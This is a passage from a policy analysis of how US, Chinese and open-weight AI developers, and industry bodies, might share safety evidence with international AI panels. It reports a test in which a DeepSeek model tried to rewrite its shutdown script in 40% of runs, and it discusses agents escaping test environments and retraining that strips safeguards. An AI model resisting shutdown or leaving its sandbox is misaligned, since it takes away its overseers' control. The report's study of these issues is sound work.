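Developers may withhold findings at the government's request even when no public law or order requires it. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the US testing institute, CAISI, that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration asked them to pause, partly because officials feared that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

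Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said that OpenAI had paused too, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all three had. The NSA is now considering stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry might need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work and the agency might get a first look at any important finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

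On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exact discovery timelines.

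To estimate how fast AI is improving at cryptography, a panel would want to know when each model first found a weakness. It would not need the methods, which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A date by itself would not help anyone break a code, but a rival or a foreign government could use the dates to judge how far ahead the American companies are, which may be why the companies withheld them.

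The proposed rules would also affect who can handle the evidence. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify work by some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read it themselves. If the government excludes a developer's own scientists because of their nationality, it is unlikely to make an exception for a panel of foreigners.

### American policy towards the panels

On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the UN panel's members and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the organisation to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) adds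 that the United States objected to the "non-transparent" selection of members and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

The panel has no power over AI companies, so the objection about authority is weak if taken literally. It makes more sense as a worry about what other governments might do with the panel's findings.

President Donald Trump took a similar position on 19 November, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That position leaves some room for a panel that only assesses evidence, though he did not endorse one.

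CAISI already tests developers' unreleased models, so it would be the obvious office to pass evidence on to a panel. But when the Commerce Department renamed the office in June 2025, it also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. CAISI could tell a panel that it had checked a company's figures, or help the company remove controlled details. Its staff would probably not do either for the UN panel without approval from more senior officials.

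### Why a company may heed disapproval

The vote, the speeches and CAISI's instructions do not make it illegal for an American company to help the panel. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on it. But developers need the government's goodwill in other matters. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and federal agencies can usually end a contract because they no longer want it. In early 2026 the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

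A developer may stand to lose more from the government's influence over releases than from losing its contracts. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models in a largely secret process. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a day from its best model. An 18-day suspension, like the one in June, would cost it $180 million. If helping the panel raised the chance of such a suspension by two percentage points, the expected cost would be $3.6 million. The developer would also struggle to prove that the suspension was a punishment, since officials could always cite a security concern.

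There is no public evidence that the government has punished a company for helping either panel. Seven months after the vote, the UN panel's September brief drew on OpenAI's disclosures, but OpenAI had other reasons to publish them and did not have to deal with the panel directly. A developer planning to send the panel confidential files could ask the Commerce Department to confirm in writing that it did not object. If the department refused to answer, the company would at least know that it was taking a political risk.

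### Whether the limits are justified

The argument for strict limits is that a secret can't be taken back once it is shared. China's 2017 intelligence law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese scientist might have to hand over a panel's files despite promising to keep them confidential. Officials also worry that, although one test score reveals little, scores from five developers, combined with dates and short descriptions of the tests, could show a foreign government which approach to a cyberattack was worth pursuing.

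Critics doubt that secrecy works for long. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the cryptography research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, although both companies have an interest in avoiding restrictions.

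This argument applies to discoveries that others can repeat, such as a weakness in a cipher that a foreign laboratory could also find. Only OpenAI can tell a panel how often its agents had left their permitted environment, and that number would be of little use to an attacker. Most of the evidence that the panels lack is of this second kind and would not normally need an export licence, though a company would still have to check whether sanctions or a government contract restrict what it can share.

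The limits conflict with a panel's work when the panel needs to know how close a model came to giving someone a usable weapon. Two American panel members, Kumar and Palmer, could read unclassified transcripts in the United States without an export licence, because showing technology to an American there is not an export. They could then tell the other members whether the developer's conclusion was sound without repeating any instructions from the transcripts. Kumar works on data mining and Palmer on linguistics, so they would need help from American biologists or security experts. The other 38 members would also have to trust two Americans' assessment of an American company.

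## Chinese developers and the Chinese state

The Chinese government supports the UN panel that the US government opposes, but Chinese developers still cannot freely share information with it. Several laws let officials decide what information about Chinese technology may leave the country. Some are so broad that a careful company would ask permission before sending a panel anything it had not already published.

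### Which laws reach a UN panel

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, probably does not restrict sharing data with a UN scientific panel. In Cyber Policy Portal's translation, nobody in China may give data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without official approval, and a scientific panel is neither. The *International AI Safety Report* is a harder case, because its advisers have included officials from the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. A Chinese lawyer might treat a file that reached those officials as data given to an overseas law enforcement body. Breaches can bring fines of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000), according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law does not name the authority that grants approval, so a company seeking approval might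 not know whom to ask.

Security reviews of data exports are more likely to matter, because they apply to any foreign recipient. A company must pass a review by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it exports "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. Under rules from 2024, a company must seek a review on this ground only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. It is unclear whether test results or incident logs count. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, warns that high-tech data relevant to national security are "highly likely to be deemed important data" if they are not already state secrets.

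State-secrets law carries the heaviest penalties. Chinese criminal law punishes anyone who unlawfully gives state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation outside China, usually with five to ten years in prison, and makes no exception for the UN. Intelligence can include unpublished matters that affect national security, even if nobody has classified them. A yearly count of incidents is unlikely to qualify, but a record of an AI agent breaking into a Chinese power company might.

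China also controls exports of technology. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), there is one list of technologies that nobody may export and a much longer list of restricted ones. On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

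In a question-and-answer text from state television, a commerce ministry spokesperson explained the draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted from export (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Technology already public through open releases or academic papers is exempt, and foreigners may still use a restricted model online. If a foreign customer can query a model without an export licence, an international panel should be able to read its answers too. Hacking transcripts may be an exception, because the draft bans exports of technology for generating malicious code.

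It is less clear whether describing an unpublished training method to a panel would be an export. Chinese regulations define technology exports as transfers through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a panel neither buys nor licenses anything. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the proposed technologies that transfer ownership or license use abroad, according to the announcement in 新华网's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The announcement also lets the commerce ministry add other cases. Companies must name the recipient, the country and the intended use. If the ministry extended the registration requirement to panels, officials would learn of each request before the panel received any evidence.

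Sharing through a foreign subsidiary might not avoid these rules. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), the state planning agency cited both the technology catalogue and the data-export rules in a 2026 decision on Manus, an AI agent company that had moved its headquarters to Singapore. The agency reasoned that Manus had developed its core technology in China and had not fully separated from its Chinese affiliates.

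The table gives estimates of how the rules would apply to evidence a panel might request. No Chinese authority has ruled on any of these cases.

| Evidence | Could the company send it to a UN panel? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores of a released model | Probably | None, unless the scores concern a sensitive subject |
| Yearly count of incidents | Probably, though a cautious company would ask first | Unclear definition of important data |
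| Users' conversations | Only in small or anonymised sets | Personal information rules, with a security review above one million people |
| Training methods of a very large unreleased model | Perhaps, with a licence | Technology catalogue |
| Transcripts of successful hacking | Probably not | Proposed export ban and state-secrets law |
| Records of an attack on Chinese infrastructure | Only if the government agreed | State-secrets law |

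### What the government wants from the panel

When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026, China asked it to make capacity-building (helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure) a "core issue", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Two Chinese scientists sit on the panel, the maximum for any country. In April, a Chinese envoy in Vienna called the UN the main channel for governing AI, Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reported.

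Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from a meeting that President Xi Jinping opened in Shanghai in July, also supports the panel. It calls on leading AI companies to "advance R&D with prudence" and equip their models with guardrails, but it does not ask them to give the panel evidence, so this support requires no disclosure from Chinese developers. The panel would need developers' internal records if it concentrated on dangerous capabilities, but would mostly need to hear from countries that use AI if it concentrated on capacity-building.

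China is also building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that by November China had ratified the agreement and its Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members.

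*China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes WAICO as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. China presents it as compatible with the UN, whose Secretary-General attended the signing. WAICO has no scientific panel comparable to the UN's, so the two do not yet compete for the same evidence. But the draft export rules offer extra help with technology that WAICO members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making, and automatic licences for work on international standards. The ministry's explanation of the rules does not mention the UN panel. A Chinese developer would therefore find it easier to share technology with WAICO members than to work out whether it could share the same material with the UN panel.

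In July, Chinese officials also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company that took part in those talks would be unlikely to send a foreign scientist test results on an unreleased model without asking officials first. China proposed a principle of "digital sovereignty" the same month, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), and that principle fits poorly with companies deciding for themselves what to tell an international body.

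The Chinese government's support for the UN makes sharing more likely only if the government wants the particular evidence shared. If it does, a Chinese company could cooperate faster than an American one, because it would not have to fear its government's disapproval, but the panel would receive only what officials had chosen. Beijing may also prefer to discuss serious incidents directly with Washington. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue and a communications channel for incidents involving advanced AI, and neither the dialogue nor the channel has to involve a panel.

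### What Chinese developers disclose now

Chinese developers already give their own government evidence about their models. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that public chatbots and their underlying models must pass an official review, which is a de facto licence. Under technical requirements from 2024, a company must test its model on at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The questions cover 31 types of risk, including challenges to "core socialist values", discrimination and infringement of people's rights.

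These files would help a panel less than their volume suggests, because they mainly show whether a chatbot avoids forbidden content, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape from a test environment. Regulators are still adding to the system. Mok (2026) reports in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* that a national standards committee issued a draft for grading the security of AI applications in July 2026.

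In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, promising to test their models for weaknesses, set up safety teams and be more open. Eighteen months later, those three had still not published safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave each of them an F for risk assessment. The reviewers did not grade Moonshot or MiniMax.

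The reviewers credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about how often its models misbehave, and Z.ai with having some procedures for responding to incidents. But they called the Chinese companies' reliance on government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The companies might reply that obeying a regulator with real power is worth more than publishing a framework that nobody enforces. Either way, a company that leaves safety to its regulator has little reason to prepare evidence for anyone else.

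DeepSeek made its best disclosure through a scientific journal. In September 2025 *Nature* published its paper on the R1 model, after reviewers asked for more detail and the team added information about training data and safety. DeepSeek acknowledged that users who got around R1's safeguards could obtain dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives. The company may have agreed to these disclosures because a *Nature* paper brings scientific prestige. A panel cannot offer such a publication, but it could encourage journals to ask for the safety results it needs and then cite them as existing research.

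Domestic research bodies also publish evidence. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory reported tests of Chinese and American models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that none had crossed its red lines. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutions formed in early 2025, is known more for representing Chinese experts abroad than for testing. Neither body can compel a developer to hand over its internal records.

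### Chips and accusations

American restrictions give Chinese developers a reason to conceal how they train their models. The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and in November 2026 it extended its controls to remote computing. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that the limits have pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient and to attract more users. AsiaOne reports that they are also finding workarounds. A panel's questions could expose these workarounds.

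Suppose a developer tells a panel that training a model took 5 × 10^25 operations and 60 days. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the developer's chips performed roughly 10^19 operations a second. If each chip averaged 4 × 10^14, the developer must have used about 24,000 of them. American officials could compare that number with the developer's known chip purchases. If the developer also named the data centre it had rented abroad, the officials could try to cut off the developer's access to it.

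Chinese companies have been more open in the past. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, using 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. In April 2025 a US congressional committee questioned how DeepSeek had obtained its chips and asked Nvidia about its sales. DeepSeek's commercial success probably attracted more attention than the figures did, but a company watching would still have learned that US officials take an interest in training details. A panel could usually avoid asking about chips, since it does not need to know where a model was trained to judge whether it is dangerous.

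Sharing evidence about training data carries a similar risk. A developer that had distilled American models would be giving the panel proof of it, though one that had not could clear its name by showing its records to independent experts. American companies' counts of how much the accused firms accessed their models vary widely from firm to firm. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison of Chinese and American policy, argues that these counts show only minimal access by some Chinese developers, citing DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore has the best case and the most to gain from an independent review, but it would first need to trust the panel's American members to treat its records fairly.

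Accusations of military ties are harder to answer with safety evidence. The US government put Z.ai on its export blacklist in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernise China's armed forces, which the company disputed. Alibaba Cloud also denies having military ties. Tests of whether a model can design a weapon would not show who the developer's customers are, and the developer would probably worry that critics would quote an alarming result as further proof. A good result would be unlikely to get a company removed from the blacklist.

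Foreign bans have had more varied outcomes. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, where regulators had similar concerns, DeepSeek suspended downloads of its app in February, cooperated with the regulator and changed its privacy policy. Downloads resumed in April. Cooperation seems to have helped DeepSeek in South Korea, but both disputes were about privacy, so a panel's assessment of dangerous capabilities would not have settled either.

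It is hard to estimate how much international credibility would help Chinese developers sell their models. Chinese models have gained ground abroad because they are cheap and increasingly capable, according to AsiaOne, and customers who want a cheap model may not care what a UN panel thinks of it. Governments and banks might care more. A company that withholds evidence can also still get bad publicity. In September 2025 the US testing institute CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to manipulate than leading American ones. CAISI could test them without DeepSeek's help because anyone could download them. A company could dispute such findings by giving a panel its own results.

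There is little evidence about the companies' motives. None of them appears to have said publicly how it would answer a panel's request, and most of what outsiders know about their views comes from officials, state media or American accusers. Officials tend to speak about fairness between countries. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers", according to China Daily (2026). A scholar quoted by Fudan University calls for dismantling "small yard, high fence" barriers, meaning Washington's technology restrictions. The companies may share these views or may find it unwise to contradict them.

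### Requests that Beijing could approve

A panel would have the best chance of getting answers about released models, because the technology is already public and they would reveal little about chips. It could also ask the commerce ministry to extend the automatic licences for standards work to named scientific panels, and the internet regulator to confirm that incident counts are not important data. The ministry asked for public comments on its draft by 15 November, so the final list may still change. Approval would let Beijing offer some evidence that its support for the UN is more than diplomatic, with little risk to national security.

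For more sensitive records, the panel's two Chinese members could read the files in China and report only their verdict, as its two American members could do in the United States. The Chinese members would need permission to speak about what they had read, and foreign readers might reasonably doubt whether they could report a finding that embarrassed the government. The report would be more convincing if a foreign member trusted by both Beijing and the panel also read the files, but Chinese officials would first have to approve that person's access.

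## Developers that release their model weights

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, so a panel can study what DeepSeek, Moonshot or Meta has released without asking the company. These developers can argue that they have already shared the most important evidence, and this is largely true of evidence about how a released model behaves. But a panel can learn little from the weights about how the company made the model, what it found in its own tests or what it is building next.

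### What the weights leave out

In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguishes four degrees of openness. The first three columns of the table summarize the panel's comparison, and the last is an estimate of what a panel would still have to request.

| Degree of openness | What is public | Developer's ability to limit misuse | What a panel would still have to request |
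|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | The greatest, but currently insufficient | Almost everything |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Almost none | Training data, internal tests, incident records, unreleased models |
| Open-source | The weights and some components needed to reproduce the model, such as training data | Almost none | Internal tests, incident records, unreleased models |
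| Open development (rare) | The whole process | Almost none | Mainly incidents that others reported to the developer in confidence |

Someone who runs an open-weight model can read its raw reasoning, study its activations and measure how quickly retraining removes its safeguards. But they cannot see whether the developer filtered dangerous biology papers out of the training data, how earlier versions misbehaved, or which safeguards the developer tried and abandoned.

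The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, comes close to open development with its Olmo models. It released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with the training data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. Researchers can search the data for a dangerous text, or find the point in training at which a behaviour appeared. But the largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, while Mistral's latest has about a trillion. A panel can use Olmo to learn what full disclosure involves, but it can't learn much from Olmo about the most capable models.

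### Who still releases their strongest models

Meta, once the best-known American developer of open models, now keeps some of its models closed. Its first Muse Spark model was closed when it appeared in April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In August, Meta released a new open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for lower US barriers to such models (Reuters, 2026, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*). In October, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, but it is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced model it had just launched, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang cited security and performance as reasons for keeping it closed (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

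Mistral still releases the weights of its flagship model, but its licence terms have become stricter. Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that the company offered Mistral Large 4 only as an online preview from 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The previous model had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), while the new licence restricts companies that want to sell hosting of the model, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

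The leading Chinese developers have also kept releasing weights, but with more conditions than before. Moonshot requires commercial licences for large-scale use of Kimi K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that in October, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a Chinese registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad.

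On 3 December, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that a model cleared for DeepSeek's website and programming interface will now need a separate approval before the company releases its weights. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but some future models may stay closed. The summary is still progress on disclosure, since DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by June.

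### Why their incentives differ

Open-weight developers should lose less than closed ones by sharing test results. Rivals can already run the model and read its reasoning, so they would gain little from a thousand leaked transcripts. In the earlier worked example on reputation, cutting the cost of disclosure from 0.3 to 0.1 would reduce the share of companies that stay silent from 60% to 20%.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all release weights, a D+ or lower for information sharing. Mistral ranked last overall among the nine companies. One explanation is that silence looks less suspicious when anyone can test the product. In Grossman's example, a buyer who could open the box before paying would not worry much about a blank label. Some of these companies may also have little to disclose, and the Institute's reviewers wrote that Mistral's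 leadership consistently downplays the risks of frontier AI.

Developers that release their model weights still have some secrets that would be damaging to share. Authors have sued Meta over the books it used to train its Llama models, so disclosing a full list of training data could harm the company more than disclosing any test score. Muse Wonder is as secret as any model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Meta would have the same reasons to protect it as those companies have to protect theirs.

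Open-weight developers also have less usage data to offer, because they cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven outside platforms that offer the model and explains how to run it at home on two Mac Studio computers. A panel could ask the platforms for usage data, but nobody could supply it for copies run at home. The platforms might be better sources than Meta, because many of them host models from several developers and could compare how people use each one.

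Licences could fill part of this gap. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) reports that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta to deploy Muse Spark Open. Meta could require them to report serious incidents as part of that agreement.

The largest difference is that a developer cannot withdraw released weights. Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable for everyone in June, but if Meta deleted its own copy of Muse Spark Open, everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. If a panel found after release that the model was dangerous, Meta would be blamed for a problem it could not fix, and governments would have a reason to restrict its next release.

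Chinese developers face a similar risk. In July, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability", and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts warn stricter rules may be close as open models catch up with the best closed ones. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argues that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but wants it known that it can. A developer could reasonably fear that sharing its own evidence would lead Beijing to choose stricter rules.

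Advocates of openness would dispute which evidence counts against a model. Zuckerberg, in *The Future is for Everyone*, calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety" and sees danger in leaving the technology to a few institutions. On this view, a model's ability to find software flaws is also a benefit, because defenders can use it. Mistral markets Large 4 to security teams for this reason. An open-weight developer would have more reason to cooperate with a panel that reported such benefits alongside the risks.

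Smaller companies may also lack the staff to answer requests. The Future of Life Institute's survey has 34 questions and the G7/OECD questionnaire has 39. If each answer took four hours to write and check with lawyers, both would take about 290 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. That is a small burden for Meta but could be a large one for a start-up. Still, lack of staff cannot be the main reason companies don't respond, because Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and Alibaba, a much larger company, did not.

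### How the law treats open models

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of some open models. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Article 53 exempts developers of free and open-source models from this requirement, but they still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training data.

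The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Constantin points out that frontier models fall into this group.

Training Mistral Large 4 probably took more than 10^25 operations too. According to KIberblick, Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia chips. If each chip averaged 10^15 operations a second, together they would pass 10^25 operations in about 30 days, and training a flagship model usually takes longer than that.

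A restrictive licence can also end the exemption. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model is not open-source if some users need a separate commercial licence. The current licences of Meta, Moonshot and Mistral would probably fail this test even for a small model, while the MIT licence that DeepSeek mostly uses would pass.

The exemption therefore removes little evidence about the most capable models. Their developers must already prepare much of the evidence a panel would want, at least for models they offer in the EU. But the regulator must keep the confidential parts secret, so a panel would still need each developer's consent to read them.

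US export rules exempt material that is already public, so a panel member in Beijing can download Muse Spark Open without a licence. Meta might still need a licence to share its unpublished records of testing the model for cyberattacks.

### Whether outside testing is enough

A recent test of a DeepSeek model shows what outsiders can learn without a developer's help. In late November, Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs, according to ChinaTechNews. With the provider's filters switched on, the rate was 12%. The 40% figure is more relevant to people who download the model, because the filters do not come with the weights. A panel could cite both figures as existing research without asking DeepSeek for anything.

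DeepSeek published its risk policy about a week later. It had probably been working on the policy for more than a week, so the test may not have prompted it. But the policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which suggests that outside researchers can influence a developer without seeing its internal evidence.

Outside observers could download the weights of Muse Spark Open and test it, but they still had to guess why it was less capable than Muse Spark 1.3, which came out earlier. Many suspected that Meta's extra safety training had damaged the open version. Lambert thinks it was more likely a version of Muse Spark 1.2 that had lost about one point on a widely used index.

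People can retrain an open-weight model to undo its safety training, so a panel would need to know what Meta's model could do before that training and how much of that ability returns after such retraining. When Meta released the weights, it wrote that the model had met the company's thresholds for release and that a full evaluation report would be "available soon".

Outsiders can try retraining a model whose weights are public, but a serious attempt takes a lot of skill and computing power. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version of the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. That version was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered. Few outside groups could have run that experiment. A panel could leave tests of ordinary behaviour to outsiders and ask developers for the results of experiments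 like OpenAI's.

### Offers that would suit them

Free testing before release is probably the most useful offer, because a developer can still act on a bad result. DeepSeek has a separate approval step for open weights, which would be a natural time for the testing. Mistral left 23 days between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights, which would have been enough for a short assessment. A government institute or private evaluator could do the testing, and the developer could agree in advance that the panel would receive the results after release.

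The evaluator should focus on what customers cannot test through a preview. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on three public sets of test questions, the highest rate it measured among open models. Anyone can now check that figure, but an attacker would retrain the model before using it. With early access to the weights, an evaluator could measure how far the rate falls after a day of retraining.

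The evaluator would also have to repeat some tests on the final version. Mistral kept training Large 4 during those 23 days, and the model's score on one coding benchmark rose from 28% to 41%.

Letting developers reuse one answer for many requests would help smaller companies most. The panel could accept what a developer had already written for the G7/OECD scheme or the EU regulator and ask only about what was missing. This would help less with companies that have answered neither, and the panel would receive any vague answers along with the rest.

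Developers may also want protection from being singled out, but anonymity works poorly for open models. If a panel wrote that an unnamed model had completed 30% of a public set of hacking tasks, anyone could run the same tasks on the leading open models and work out which one it was. The panel could instead cover all the leading models, open and closed, using the same tests. Concordia AI's 40% would be easier to interpret next to the equivalent figures for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open.

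When deciding whether to release a model, DeepSeek plans to compare it with the strongest model that people can already download and with leading closed models. This is fair to a company whose model adds little to the existing danger, but small increases could add up if every developer did the same. Suppose each company felt free to exceed the strongest open model by five points on a test of dangerous abilities. Six releases in a row could then raise the highest open-model score by 30 points, although each company could truthfully say that it had added only five. A panel should therefore report the total increase as well as each model's contribution, even if developers would prefer to be judged only on their own contributions.

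## Industry bodies as intermediaries and the antitrust problem

A panel that wants figures from all the leading developers could ask an intermediary that collects evidence from several companies and passes on a pooled or filtered version. A company in a pool is less exposed than one that reports alone, because outsiders may not be able to tell which figures are its own. But the companies are rivals, and antitrust law (usually called competition law outside the United States) limits what they may tell each other and what they may agree to do.

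### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to such a pool in AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks, after working with their lawyers on its scope for about a year, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

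Under the agreement, members can share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking or acting without human control. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also lists nine permitted uses, including testing models and repairing safeguards. A member may not use a rival's information simply to build a better product.

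The Frontier Model Forum has published little about the results of its members' information-sharing agreement. In February 2026, it reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May it added that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any of them or say how much each company had contributed. The agreement is not public, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the exchange works.

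Neither SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) nor any start-up is a member of the Forum, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026). Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members either. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies, but for now a panel could learn nothing about DeepSeek from the Forum's pool.

### One incident on its way to a panel

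Suppose a company's agents escaped their test environment in 30 of 1,000 runs last quarter. The engineers have the transcripts, the agents' reasoning and a record of who handled the alerts. The company's lawyers decide what the intermediary receives, and they would probably approve a short summary giving the number of runs and escapes and the fault that let the agents out. The summary would leave out the agents' reasoning and any sign that staff had ignored an alert.

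The intermediary then has to make the companies' figures comparable. One company may count every attempt to reach the internet as an escape, while another counts only the successful ones. The intermediary picks a definition and adjusts or drops the figures that do not fit. This makes the data more useful, but the panel no longer sees which cases each company considered serious.

Pooling developers' results loses the most information. If one developer reports 30 escapes in 1,000 runs and five others each report 2 in 1,000, the pool contains 40 escapes in 6,000 runs, or about 0.7%. A panel that saw only this average would not know that one company's rate was 15 times that of the others. If the intermediary also gave the lowest and highest rates, 0.2% and 3%, the panel would know that there was an outlier, but not which company it was. It could ask that company what went wrong only if the intermediary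 agreed to forward the question.

Pooling also does not hide companies completely. Each member can subtract its own figures from the total, so in a pool of two, each would learn the other's numbers exactly. Under a former rule of thumb, US antitrust agencies would not normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than 25%. Six developers with equal numbers of runs would pass that test, but a pool in which one company supplied half the runs would not. The agencies withdrew the rule in 2023, partly because modern software can extract a lot from old, aggregated data. Some incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, would also identify the company even if its name were removed.

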